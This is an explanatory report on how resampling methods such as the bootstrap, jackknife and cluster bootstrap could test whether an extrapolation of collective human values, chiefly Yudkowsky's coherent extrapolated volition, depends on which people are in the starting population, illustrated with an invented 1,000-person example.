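# Resampling the starting population when extrapolating collective human values

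## What is being resampled, and why?

Some proposals for advanced AI would have the system act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, rather than on what they say they want today. Working out those better-informed wishes is called extrapolation. It starts from the present preferences of some group of people, called the starting population ("extrapolation base" in older texts). Resampling the starting population means repeating the procedure on slightly different sets of people, usually many times, to see whether the result changes. Statisticians routinely do this with surveys and experiments, but it is less clear what the same tests would measure when applied to an extrapolation of human values.

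### Fred and the two boxes

The best-known proposal is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what was then the Singularity Institute. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a man called Fred, who must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but leave him without the diamond. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in the fuller sense his volition, which here is box B, because Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

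That extrapolation is so short that most people would not notice making it. Yudkowsky then considers a longer one. Suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and the question is what the code of a safe AI should look like. He would need years of education to answer, and versions of him with slightly different histories would write different code. Yet some of his present wishes bear on the question. For example, he would not want anyone to build a machine that turns the solar system into paperclips, even if he doesn't know what a paperclip is.

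Yudkowsky names three things that can go wrong along the way, and admits that the categories are ad hoc:

- Spread is unpredictability. If the best forecast is a 30% chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow, his volition about bananas has spread.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Fred is muddled if he would refuse the banana on getting it and complain on not getting it.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present person. At short distance Fred agrees as soon as he hears the explanation. Medium distance takes long education and argument, and at long distance he finds the wish incomprehensible.

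This report uses "spread" in Yudkowsky's sense, to mean the range of possible answers to what one fixed set of people would come to want. Resampling also produces a range of possible answers, so the two are easy to confuse, but the variation in resampling comes from changing the set of people.

CEV extrapolates the wishes of all of humanity. The AI works out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had "grown up farther together", and it acts where the resulting wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later and plainer statement of the proposal, suggests that nearly everyone's extrapolated wishes might include not being turned into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that. People may never agree on pizza toppings, even after extrapolation, so the AI should not intervene there.

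Agreement in this sense depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as on how many people share them. Yudkowsky allows that a strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one among 60%. (If strengths added up, each member of the 10% would have to care six times as much.) He also wants it to be easier to block a shared wish than to create one, and he accepts that humanity may turn out to want nothing coherent. CEV is only the initial procedure, and the extrapolated population may rewrite or replace it, including the rules about who counts.

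### Three inputs and two stages

Without the detail, any such procedure is a function:

idealised outcome = F(people, weights, method)

The idealised outcome is what the whole procedure returns, such as a chosen policy, a ranking, or a set of shared wishes. The people are the starting population, and the weights set how much each person counts. The method is everything else, and it has two stages.

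The extrapolation stage takes each person's present preferences and returns the preferences that person would hold after learning and reflecting. The aggregation stage uses a rule to combine all of these into one outcome. One possible rule is the weighted mean, Σ*w*ᵢ*e*ᵢ / Σ*w*ᵢ, where *e*ᵢ is the extrapolated strength of person *i*'s preference for policy X over policy Y (positive if the person favours X) and *w*ᵢ is the person's weight. X wins if the mean is above zero. Another possible rule is a majority vote, which depends only on the sign of each *e*ᵢ.

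This division draws heavily on *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020), which sorts the designer's decisions into three groups: standing (who counts), measurement (how to obtain each person's values, including whether and how to idealise them), and aggregation (how to combine them). Standing corresponds to the people in the function above, measurement to the extrapolation stage, and aggregation to the weights and the rule together.

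Treating extrapolation and aggregation as separate stages is a significant simplification for CEV. Yudkowsky's procedure is supposed to model how people change one another's minds, rather than extrapolate each person as if "alone in a padded cell". Suppose Ana's considered view depends on an argument she would have heard from Ben. Taking Ben out of the starting population then removes his preference and also changes hers. A proper test would have to rerun both stages without him. Redoing only the aggregation, with the preferences already extrapolated, takes far less computation but misses how Ben's absence would change everyone else's preferences.

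The tests vary the people and their weights and hold the method fixed. These two inputs are closely related, since leaving a person out gives that person a weight of zero and drawing someone twice gives a weight of two. Changing the method is a separate inquiry with many options, such as how long people should reflect and whether they do it alone or in groups. The one exception is that the tests compare two aggregation rules, the mean and the majority vote, because a result may be stable under only one of them.

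### Reasons to test

Yudkowsky saw early that the starting point might matter. He wrote that different satisfactory definitions of volition may settle into different self-consistent endpoints, "Or they may all converge to essentially the same endpoint." He thought several endpoints would be fine so long as each was a good place to live. He was discussing how the programmers define a volition, not who is included, so applying this concern to the starting population extends his argument slightly. If a process can rewrite its own rules, changing who does the first rewriting changes where it begins, and whether reflection would then make the results converge is an open question.

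His advice for handling unpredictability also applies here. Where extrapolated wishes do not converge, the AI should compute the spread and leave options open. He imagines an approximate extrapolation that gives 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of the population would agree on some proposition. That interval allows for error in predicting a given population. It would be just as narrow if only 40% of a different population would agree, and we could discover that difference only by running a test with different people.

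Baum gives a more practical reason. He argues that designers can't leave the question of who counts to the AI, because the way they set up the process determines how it will treat the question. He compares this to women's suffrage, which in the United States and elsewhere came about when men voted for it. He also gives the everyday example of a self-driving car that learns its driving style from its occupants. It may go faster and pollute more than a car that uses the same learning method but also learns from the people outside it. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, takes up Baum's point that procedures for combining individual views seem unable to settle such questions about themselves, and suggests that CEV may need the same kind of decisions.

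Manipulation is another reason to resample. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, a later paper from Baum's institute, argues that people can manipulate standing, measurement and aggregation. If an outcome depends on a handful of people, anyone who wants to change it knows whom to influence, so it would be better for the designers to discover that dependence first.

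*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) finds the CEV framing not very useful and denies that the ethics of different cultures rest on a shared human core. This denial is a reason to want the test, because if there is no shared core, leaving out a large culture should change the outcome on at least some questions. An unchanged outcome would be weaker evidence for a shared core, since it could also result from a majority large enough to outweigh everyone else.

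### Four tests and a population to try them on

Four tests do most of the work:

- The bootstrap redraws people from the sample with replacement, many times, to see how the outcome varies.
- The jackknife recomputes the outcome with one person left out, for each person in turn.
- A leave-one-group-out test recomputes the outcome with all members of one group removed.
- Reweighting keeps everyone but changes how much each person or group counts.

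An invented population of 1,000 people, choosing between policies X and Y, is enough to show how each of them behaves. Extrapolation is already finished, so each person has an extrapolated strength of preference for X over Y, which is negative if the person prefers Y.

| Group | People | Strength of preference for X over Y | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | +1 | +500 |
| B | 300 | −1 | −300 |
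| C | 150 | −2 | −300 |
| D | 50 | +4 | +200 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | mean +0.10 | +100 |

The total of +100 over 1,000 people gives a mean of +0.10, so X wins under the mean. X also wins a majority vote, because groups A and D favour it and together include 550 people, or 55%. But group D provides a larger share of X's support under the mean. It casts 50 of the 550 votes for X, about 9%, and supplies 200 of the 700 points on X's side, about 29%.

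The table assumes that a strength of +4 in one person means four times as much as +1 in another. Baum points out that weighing strength this way requires more demanding measurement than a ranking does, and that some people hold values they refuse to trade against anything, which no finite number represents well. The table also assumes a procedure that must choose either X or Y. CEV proper would quite possibly decline to act on a 55–45 split with strong feeling on the losing side, and would leave both options open. The split is deliberately close because a landslide would survive almost any test, so we would learn very little from it.

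### What stands in for an extrapolation

No one has run a full extrapolation, even for one person, so the evidence on how far an idealised outcome depends on its starting population is indirect. In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) prefer to hold AI to standards such as factual accuracy and honesty. They object that CEV "requires solving the whole extrapolation problem", and add that developers can check accuracy and competence against the outside world today but cannot check CEV's output in the same way.

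Some of the evidence is what Yudkowsky and his critics wrote about who counts and what should happen when wishes diverge. Some is statistical theory, which applies to an average of extrapolated preferences as it does to any other average, provided its assumptions hold. Small models like the one above can prove that an effect is possible, but their numbers are made up and can't be used to estimate how common it would be.

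The remaining evidence comes from studies that used real people's preferences to shape an AI system or a ranking, especially those that varied whose preferences were used. To collect such preferences, Anthropic (2023), the company behind the Claude models, asked about 1,000 Americans, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, to help pick rules for a chatbot. Participants could vote on existing rules or add their own, and they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. They largely agreed on most statements, though the analysis also found two separate opinion groups. The company used the results to write 75 principles for training a model.

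The bootstrap can use existing data to address whether a different thousand Americans would have produced the same 75 principles. But the votes record what people thought when Anthropic asked them, and nobody has observed how those views would have shifted with more knowledge and longer reflection.

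## If everyone alive is included, what is there to resample?

Anthropic's sample of a thousand Americans could easily have been a different thousand, so it makes sense to ask what another sample would have chosen. CEV has no sample to redraw, because Yudkowsky wants to start from everyone alive. Similarly, if every citizen votes in a referendum and 50.1% choose yes, nobody puts a margin of error on the result.

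The objection is right about sampling error, and the standard formula makes it exact. If a researcher draws *n* people at random from a population of *N*, never drawing anyone twice, then

standard error of the mean = (*S* / √*n*) × √(1 − *n*/*N*)

Here *S* is the standard deviation of preferences in the population, and the standard error is the typical gap between the sample's mean and the population's. The second factor, the finite population correction, is close to 1 when the sample is a small part of the population and zero when the sample is the whole population.

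In the invented population of 1,000 people, *S* is about 1.48 and X leads with a mean of +0.10:

| People drawn | Standard error without the correction | Standard error with it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.148 | 0.140 |
| 500 | 0.066 | 0.047 |
| 900 | 0.049 | 0.016 |
| 1,000 | 0.047 | 0 |

An ordinary bootstrap leaves out the correction. Applied to all 1,000 people, it would give a standard error of about 0.047, which makes X's lead look fairly uncertain even though the lead is exact for these people. Anyone who bootstraps a complete population has to explain what that population is supposed to be a sample of.

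### Draws, decisions and weights

Sampling error is only one reason to wonder whether different people would have produced a different outcome. The invented population separates it from two others:

| Question | Test | Result for the 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Would another draw from the same pool agree? | Bootstrap | There is no other draw, so the error is zero |
| Would another decision about who counts agree? | Leave groups out, or add outsiders | Adding 60 people at −2 turns the total from +100 to −20, so Y wins under the mean |
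| Would another set of weights agree? | Reweighting | Counting each member of group C twice turns the total to −200, so Y wins |

The jackknife removes people one at a time, so it is mostly relevant to decisions about who counts, although statisticians also use it to estimate sampling error.

Including everyone settles the question about draws but leaves the other two open. Sixty newcomers can reverse a result with no sampling error, though X would still win a majority vote by 550 to 510. Yudkowsky concedes the general point: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

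### People who might have existed

Social scientists often have data on every case, such as all fifty American states. Berk, Western and Weiss (1995) call this an apparent population, meaning that nobody could collect more data even in principle. They observe that sociologists commonly apply statistical inference to such data anyway.

One way to justify resampling everyone alive is to treat them as one draw from a superpopulation, a larger set of people who might have existed. If a few million couples had never met, a different set of people would be alive today. If that would have changed the idealised outcome, then the outcome depends partly on luck, which seems worth knowing.

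But this changes the question, because CEV asks what existing people would want. A referendum is just as valid even though the voters' parents might have had other children. Yudkowsky is also fairly relaxed about luck. He writes that the programmers' choices and a bird chirping at their window may both have a huge impact on humanity's destiny.

Nobody knows the selection probabilities either. A pollster who draws names from a register knows each person's chance of selection, but there is no register of possible people, so the superpopulation is a model and the error estimate depends on it. *Bayes, buttressed by design-based ideas, is the best overarching paradigm* (2022), an article on survey statistics, discusses the argument that all models are wrong, so conclusions drawn from them must be wrong too, and it is better to rely on how the researcher actually selected the sample. The article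 calls this reasoning plausible but too simple. That is fair for surveys, but for a complete population, relying on the actual selection gives an error of zero again, so any other estimate has to come from the model.

The arithmetic is a bigger problem for the superpopulation reply than the philosophy. Suppose the eight billion people alive were drawn independently, each equally likely to favour X or Y. The number favouring X would typically vary by about 45,000, or 0.0006 percentage points, from one such population to another, which could matter only if X and Y were almost exactly tied.

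People aren't independent, because they share languages, religions and wars. If we instead imagine humanity as a random draw of 200 nations of equal size, each entirely for X or entirely for Y, the typical variation would be about 3.5 percentage points. If we imagine it as a draw of one whole civilisation, we have a sample of one, and we can't learn how another civilisation would differ by resampling this one's members. So for all of humanity, the variation the bootstrap estimates is either negligible or mostly a consequence of how someone chose to imagine the draw.

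A better reason to stay uncertain after including everyone is that we see only one outcome for each person. If a trial enrols every resident of a town and gives half of them a drug, some doubt about the drug's effect remains because nobody can observe the same resident both with and without it. An extrapolation leaves similar doubt if it takes each person through the arguments in only one order, since another order might have led elsewhere. This is what Yudkowsky calls spread, and measuring it requires rerunning the extrapolation on the same people.

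### What the 78% to 82% interval covers

Yudkowsky's 99% interval for how many people would agree on a proposition comes from a discussion of simulation, although it looks like a survey's margin of error. He is considering what happens if an AI can't model people without simulating them in so much detail that the simulation is itself a person. He says that avoiding such simulations may limit how well the AI can predict any one individual, while leaving it much better at predicting a planet's population. The interval expresses how closely such a prediction would match a perfect extrapolation of the same people.

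A survey could produce an interval of the same width. With 80% agreement, a margin of 2 percentage points and 99% confidence, the required sample is

*n* = 2.576² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.02² ≈ 2,650

That is 2,650 people drawn at random, each extrapolated without error.

Roughly the same interval can also arise without sampling. Suppose the AI predicts all eight billion people's views, misreads 10% of those who agree and 10% of those who disagree, and counts 74% in agreement. The true figure is then (0.74 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.20), or 80%. If the programmers know only that the error rate is between 8% and 12%, the true figure could be between about 79% and 82%.

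Including more people wouldn't narrow that range, because the same unknown error rate applies to all of them. A bootstrap wouldn't reveal the problem, because every redraw would come out near 74%, which is wrong. Yudkowsky raises a similar worry when he says that the ban on sentient simulations might create systematic biases.

Neither version covers a change in who is included. If the starting population grew by a quarter and 40% of the newcomers agreed, overall agreement would drop from 80% to 72%.

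### If only some people can take part

Sampling error would return if the programmers could extrapolate only some of humanity. In a 2011 essay, *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, a forum user called Phlebas doubted that anyone would have the resources to scan seven billion brains before switching the AI on, and asked what would happen to people who refused. Commenters suggested a lottery or a random sample of humankind.

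A bootstrap fits a lottery well, and the calculation above suggests that a few thousand winners would be enough to estimate broad agreement, but too few to reliably include small groups. If a group makes up one person in 10,000, or about 800,000 people worldwide, there is a 77% chance that a sample of 2,650 contains none of them. This matters for CEV because a few people with strong objections are supposed to be able to block a weakly shared wish. The bootstrap can't detect that such people are missing, since it only redraws people who are already in the sample. Phlebas also considers a lottery open to anyone who applies. In that case, the bootstrap would estimate how results vary across draws from the applicants, who may differ from everyone else.

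Phlebas prefers a select group, such as Nobel laureates other than Peace Prize winners, because he or she credits them with superior intellect and character and expects a fairly similar group to have fewer conflicting wishes. Phlebas also argues that a single person might turn out to be a psychopath, a risk that shrinks as the group grows. A larger group dilutes the influence of one bad member but doesn't correct a fault that the members share, and Phlebas admits that the laureates might all come under the influence of one ideology. Commenters objected that scientific achievement isn't evidence of good morals, and that CEV already asks what people would want if they were smarter.

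Resampling the laureates would probably give very stable results because they resemble one another, but that stability would not be evidence that they were the right people to start from.

Yudkowsky answered a similar suggestion in 2004. He strongly dislikes weighting people by wisdom and kindness, and says that programmers who wrote their own definitions of those qualities into the search for leaders would be taking over the world by proxy. If even the best people might not be good enough, their wishes would need extrapolating too, and he sees no reason to extrapolate only theirs.

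### Why the living?

Yudkowsky would begin with the billions of humans "as they exist today" and let them decide whether to admit chimpanzees in a later round. Arbital defends that boundary against several alternatives, and its reasons vary a lot from one to the next.

For mammals, it gives three reasons to keep them out at the start:

- People could be wrong that mammals matter morally. If humans would come to care about them on reflection, the extrapolation will act on that anyway.
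- Extrapolated animals might want terrible things, such as ruling over other suffering animals.
- Some people may never care about animals. It seems fair that those who do should spend some of their own influence on protecting them.

The first of these is the claim that the starting population partly corrects itself, because the people inside it can speak for those outside. But this holds only if the people inside would come to care about those outside, and a rerun that included the outsiders would help test whether they would.

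Arbital also points out that contributors to the AI project could use the first two reasons to justify extrapolating only themselves. They could argue that if including everyone else is right, they will realise it on reflection, and that everyone else might want something horrible. The argument therefore has to depend on the third reason, which is about fairness and avoiding a fight over who rules the world. Unlike animals and distant aliens, living humans can support the project, permit it or get angry about it.

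The dead are harder to exclude, because some of them contributed to the project's ideas and their wishes are unlikely to be alien. Arbital excludes them for simplicity, since people could settle on "everyone alive" without negotiating, and a large majority of the living could still choose to include someone like the physicist Leo Szilard. It adds that Szilard can't complain about being left out. That is a reason about political support, and on its own it would also exclude infants and uncontacted tribes. Arbital includes those groups because ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring the dead, because they will have to live in the resulting future, and because their relatives might object.

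Including infants also leaves open how to treat them. Yudkowsky points out that a six-month-old's mind contains no plan to become an adult, so extrapolating it in isolation might produce something other than a grown human.

Contributors do get a special role in one version of the proposal. To guard against a selfish majority, Arbital suggests extrapolating everyone, then separately extrapolating the contributors, weighted by how much they contributed. The extrapolated contributors then get a yes-or-no vote on the first result. If they reject it, the AI tries again without the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would ignore everyone else's welfare if given the power. If they reject the second result, the AI shuts down. Because this design has two starting populations and the smaller one holds a veto, resampling only the larger one would miss how the outcome depends on who the contributors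 are.

A commenter on the same page doubts that "everyone alive, equally" is such an obvious place to settle, and lists five rules that different people might defend:

- equal weight for each living person
- equal weight for every creature whose wishes the AI could plausibly extrapolate
- weight according to current influence in the world
- equal weight for every human who has ever lived
- weight for people who would have existed in future generations

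The commenter also argues that equal weights would work against Arbital's aim of avoiding conflict, because they would take influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator, the people best placed to cause trouble. The natural way to keep everyone cooperating would be to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to defect. The commenter accepts that enormous growth in wealth might satisfy people who just want happy, normal lives, but not people with incompatible wishes about the world as a whole.

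These rules differ widely. Demographers usually estimate that well over 100 billion humans have ever lived, so under the fourth rule the living would get only about 7% of the weight. Because nobody draws the rule at random, there is no standard error for choosing the wrong one. To learn whether the choice matters, someone would have to run the procedure under each rule and compare the outcomes.

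## Would another draw of people give the same outcome?

Choosing a rule about who counts involves no chance, but if programmers can extrapolate only a few thousand of the people it admits, they may pick them at random. Another random sample might favour a different policy. The direct way to check is to draw new samples, which means recruiting and extrapolating a few thousand new people each time. The bootstrap is an easier substitute that resamples the people already in the sample.

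Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, introduced the technique for random samples of any kind. For a starting population of *n* people it goes like this:

1. Draw *n* people at random from the sample, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some people will appear several times, and any given person will be missing from about 37% of the redraws.
2. Apply the aggregation rule to the people drawn, and record which policy wins.
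3. Repeat many times, and report the share of redraws that each policy wins.

Redrawing from the sample is justified because the sample is the best available picture of the pool it came from. If the pool had exactly the sample's proportions, the redraws would vary just as fresh samples do. How well this works depends on the sample. Efron tried it on sets of only 13 numbers, to estimate how far a sample's median typically falls from the true median. Over 200 trials, the bootstrap's estimates averaged 1.01, close to the correct value of 0.95 on the scale used. But their standard deviation was 0.31, so the estimate from any one small sample could be misleading.

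Step 3 needs enough redraws to make its own randomness negligible. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, recommend 9,999 or even 99,999 unless the computation is demanding. With 9,999 redraws, a reported share of 1.6% would typically be off by about 0.1 percentage points.

### Redrawing groups A to D

So far the 1,000 people in groups A to D have been an entire population. Suppose instead that they are a random sample from a much larger pool, and that their extrapolated preferences are already known. One redraw might contain 485 members of A, 305 of B, 172 of C and 38 of D. The total is 485 − 305 − 344 + 152 = −12, so Y wins.

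For a mean, a formula gives almost the same answer as thousands of redraws. The redrawn means form a bell curve around +0.10, with a standard error of 1.48 / √1,000, or about 0.047. X therefore leads by about 2.1 standard errors, and it loses in

Φ(−0.10 / 0.0468) ≈ 1.6%

of redraws, where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Smaller samples with the same proportions give X a much less secure lead (a tied redraw counts as half a loss):

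| People in the sample | Standard error of the mean | X loses under the mean | X loses under a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.148 | 25% | 16% |
| 500 | 0.066 | 6.5% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.047 | 1.6% | under 0.1% |

X is safer under a majority vote because a vote doesn't measure how strongly group D feels. D is 5% of the sample but accounts for about 35% of the variance in preferences. The number of D members in a redraw of 1,000 typically varies by about seven, and each one moves the total by four.

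The chance that another thousand people would choose Y is higher than the bootstrap's 1.6%. The bootstrap uses the sample's lead of +0.10 as the pool's true lead, but the sample may have favoured X more than the pool does. The difference between the leads in two independent samples has a standard error √2 times that of either lead. If nothing else is known about the pool, the chance that a second sample would choose Y is therefore about 6.5% for samples of a thousand and about 32% for samples of 100.

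### People, villages and countries

The calculation above redraws people. Survey data might come as a list of answers, and it would be easy to redraw those by mistake. Suppose each person's strength of preference came from 20 questions, and each person gave the same answer to all 20. The mean of the 20,000 answers is still +0.10, but redrawing individual answers gives a standard error of about 0.010, and X almost never loses. The extra certainty is spurious, because the answers still come from only 1,000 people. Anthropic's 38,252 votes likewise came from about 1,000 participants.

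Another reason to resample whole people is that redrawing single answers creates imaginary participants with some of Ana's views and some of Ben's. A procedure for working out what a person would want after reflection must start from an actual person's preferences, including the ones that conflict.

The same problem appears one level up if recruiters choose villages and then choose people within them. Neighbours tend to resemble one another, so 50 people from one village are less informative than 50 people from all over the country. If every cluster has *M* members and the correlation between members is *ρ*, ignoring the clusters understates the variance by a factor of

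1 + (*M* − 1)*ρ*

Suppose the 1,000 people came from 20 villages, 50 from each, with a correlation of only 0.05 between people in the same village. The variance is then 3.45 times as large, the standard error rises from 0.047 to 0.087, and X loses in about one redraw in eight rather than one in 60. A cluster bootstrap accounts for this by drawing 20 villages with replacement and including everyone sampled from a village each time it is drawn.

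Whether to redraw people, villages or countries depends mainly on what the recruiters selected at random. If they drew names from a national register, people are the right unit, even though neighbours in the sample are alike, but if they drew villages, the unit is the village. People recruited together can also form a cluster. For example, if 80 people join an online survey because someone posted the link in one forum, another run of the survey might get all 80 or none of them.

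Countries are harder to resample than people, because researchers rarely choose them at random. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared the answers of ten language models with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. A respondent's country alone explained about as much of the variation in how closely the models matched individuals as 15 social and demographic characteristics combined. Anyone generalising from those respondents to other countries therefore has closer to 30 observations than to 50,000. Researchers interested only in those 30 countries can keep them fixed and redraw people within each.

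If the right level of clustering is unclear, a common rule is to use the level that gives the largest standard error. MacKinnon and colleagues consider this fairly safe, though it can make intervals unnecessarily wide. Clustering too finely is more dangerous, and the problem gets worse as the sample grows, because each village or country then contains more people whom the analysis wrongly treats as independent.

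### Too few clusters

Redrawing clusters works poorly when there are only a few of them. Suppose groups A to D were four countries, picked from a larger set. A redraw consists of four countries with repeats allowed, such as A, A, C and D. X loses in 104 of the 256 equally likely sequences, or 41%. That figure is not very informative, because the sequences amount to only 35 distinct combinations, and running the bootstrap 10,000 times doesn't create more. The redraws also range from 200 people (D four times) to 2,000 (A four times), so many of them differ greatly from the original sample.

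Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2007), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, measured how much clustering matters by simulating data with 5 to 30 clusters of 30 people. The hypothesis they tested was true by construction, so a sound test at the 5% level should have rejected it 5% of the time. Tests that ignored the clusters rejected it 43% to 50% of the time. Standard corrections for clustering helped a lot but still rejected it too often. A version of the cluster bootstrap that rescales each redraw by its own standard error brought the rate down to about 8%.

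A test can also reject true hypotheses too rarely. In simulations built on wage data from six US states, the simplest cluster bootstrap rejected a true hypothesis only 0.1% of the time. Cameron and colleagues suspect that the calculation failed because many redraws contained only one state with the policy under study, or only one without it.

No number of clusters is safe in every case. According to MacKinnon and colleagues, 20 can be enough in favourable cases and 200 too few in bad ones. The worst cases have one dominant cluster, as in studies of American company law, where about half of incorporations are in Delaware. When half of a simulated sample was in one cluster, a standard test that should have rejected a true null hypothesis 5% of the time did so nearly 50% of the time, and adding more small clusters made the problem worse. The same problem could easily affect a starting population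 in which one large country supplies half of the people, as group A does in the example.

Both guides recommend the wild cluster bootstrap, which leaves every cluster in the sample and randomly keeps or reverses the sign of each one's departure from the fitted average. In simulations by Cameron and colleagues, it rejected true hypotheses close to the intended 5% of the time, even with six states. The method suits a mean of preferences that programmers have already extrapolated. It can't be used to rerun the extrapolation, because reversing a village's differences from the average would describe people who don't exist.

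### When the outcome is a winner

A slight change in the people sampled changes a mean only slightly, but it can change the winner if the lead crosses zero. This abrupt switch makes the bootstrap unreliable for the winner when the pool is close to a tie.

Suppose the pool has the proportions of groups A to D, except that D is half as large. Group D then contributes +100 instead of +200, which makes the total exactly zero. If researchers repeatedly draw samples of 1,000 from this pool, X wins in half of them. We might hope that if they bootstrapped any one sample, X would also win about half of the redraws.

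When two policies are tied in the pool, a sample will still give policy X an accidental lead, positive or negative. Measured in standard errors, this lead is a number *Z* that follows a standard bell curve. The bootstrap redraws center on that lead, so X wins a share Φ(*Z*) of them, where Φ(*Z*) is the fraction of the bell curve to the left of *Z*. This share is below any value *u* when *Z* is below the point with a fraction *u* of the curve to its left, which happens with probability *u*. The share is therefore equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and in one sample in ten, one of the policies will win at least 95% of the redraws. A larger sample doesn't help, because the accidental lead and the standard error shrink together.

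Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, proved the general result for rankings and showed why the bootstrap errs towards overconfidence. If five options are tied, each should have an average rank of 3. When luck puts one option's estimate one standard error too high, the bootstrap gives it an average rank of 1.95, and the ranks vary less than they should. However, the bootstrap correctly identifies the set of ranks that each option could plausibly take.

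The same problem affects the size of the winning margin, but less severely. In samples of 1,000 from the tied pool, the winner leads by about 0.03 on average, although the true lead is zero. *Valuing Winners* (2026), an article on randomised experiments, shows that the standard bootstrap can't correct this bias when two options are exactly equal, and needs no adjustment when they differ. Namkoong (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood for Nonsmooth Functionals*, found that intervals for the value of the best option also fail when options are only nearly equal. A sample almost never contains an exact tie, so the ordinary bootstrap treats one option as the clear winner.

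One remedy is to draw fewer people each time. With redraws of *m* people from a sample of *n*, the accidental lead stays the same but the standard error grows, and X's share becomes Φ(*Z*√(*m*/*n*)). For example, if X wins 95% of ordinary redraws from a sample of 1,000 by luck, it wins 70% of redraws of 100. With redraws of that size, nine in ten samples from a tied pool would give X a share between 30% and 70%. As *n* grows and *m* shrinks as a fraction of *n*, the share approaches one half, the correct value for a tied pool.

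Smaller redraws also matter for rules that depend on the most extreme person, such as one that lets the strongest single objection block a policy. *CLT and Edgeworth Expansion for m-out-of-n Bootstrap Estimators of The Studentized Median* (2025) includes a short proof that the ordinary bootstrap fails for the largest value in a sample. About 63% of redraws contain the person who holds that value, so at least that share return exactly the original answer, while a new sample would almost never do so. With redraws of 100 people from 1,000, only about 10% contain that person.

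Drawing fewer people makes real leads look weaker. For the original sample of groups A to D, X loses 25% of the time with redraws of 100 people, rather than 1.6%. Hall and Miller offer a way to choose *m*, but it includes a scaling factor that their theory doesn't fully determine. Both the ordinary bootstrap and smaller redraws are unreliable when the pool's true lead is about one standard error, which is between a tie and a clear lead.

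In their example, a service ranked 75 secondary schools in New South Wales by the share of final exams that earned a credit. With the ordinary bootstrap, the 95% intervals for a school's rank were more than 14 places wide on average. Redrawing only 35.5% as many exams made the intervals 58% wider, and the widest covered 81% of all possible ranks.

A simpler remedy is to report the margin along with the winner. The lucky sample from the tied pool has a mean of about +0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to +0.15, so a tie is quite possible, though "X won 95% of redraws" makes the result sound settled. For the original sample, the interval runs from 0.01 to 0.19. Margins also help to explain why removing very few votes changes some rankings of language models. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that this sensitivity depends on the gaps between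 the models' scores.

The share of redraws is still useful as a test statistic. When there is no real difference, the share is spread evenly between 0 and 1, like a p-value, so a share very near 0 or 1 is evidence against a tie. But it doesn't estimate how often another sample would agree.

### A stable answer from the wrong pool

All of this assumes that chance decided who entered the sample. If the recruiters never reached group D, the sample contains 500 members of A, 300 of B and 150 of C:

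| | With group D | Without group D |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 950 |
| Mean | +0.10 | −0.11 |
| Winner under the mean | X | Y |
| Share of redraws the winner wins | 98.4% | 99.6% |
| Winner under a majority vote | X | X |

When group D is left out, Y wins a larger share of the bootstrap redraws than X did with everyone included. No redraw can contain a member of D. Recruiting more people in the same way makes the problem worse, because with 10,000 recruits from groups A to C, Y would lead by nearly nine standard errors and lose almost no redraws. Reporting the margin doesn't help either, since its interval, −0.18 to −0.03, excludes zero and looks conclusive.

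Partial recruitment is less visible and probably more common. If members of D are half as likely as everyone else to take part, the recruits form the tied pool described above. Some runs of the project would then end in strong support for X and others in strong support for Y, and none would show that the tie came from how people signed up.

Researchers usually look for missing groups by comparing a sample with a census. That works for regions and age bands, but D is defined by what its members would want after extrapolation, which no census records. A sample could match the pool perfectly on age, sex, income and region and still contain too few members of D. The check is still worth doing because demographic gaps are a common cause of this kind of error, but passing it doesn't rule the error out.

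For the European data, Wightman and colleagues report bootstrap intervals of less than ±0.005 for each model's overall agreement with the respondents, on a scale from 0 to 1. The survey covers people aged 15 and over who live in private households. The intervals are good evidence about that population but no evidence about younger children, prisoners or people in India.

### Redrawing results or rerunning the extrapolation

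Every calculation so far has extrapolated each person once and then redrawn the results. A full bootstrap would redraw people with their present preferences and repeat the extrapolation for each redraw. For 1,000 people and 9,999 redraws, redrawing the results takes 1,000 extrapolations and some addition, while the full bootstrap takes about 10 million extrapolations. At an hour of computing per person, the first method would take six weeks and the full bootstrap more than 1,100 years on the same machine.

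If the procedure extrapolates each person separately and always gets the same answer, the two versions agree exactly and the extra computing is wasted. Chance variation that affects each person independently makes little difference either, because the people who happened to come out unusually high or low are already in the sample. The versions can differ in three situations:

- People change one another's minds during extrapolation, as Ben changes Ana's.
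- The procedure learns from the sample as a whole, for example by fitting one model to everybody and using it to predict each person's considered views.
- Some accident of the run affects everyone at once, such as which argument they all hear first.

In all three, redrawing finished results will usually understate how much a new sample could change the outcome.

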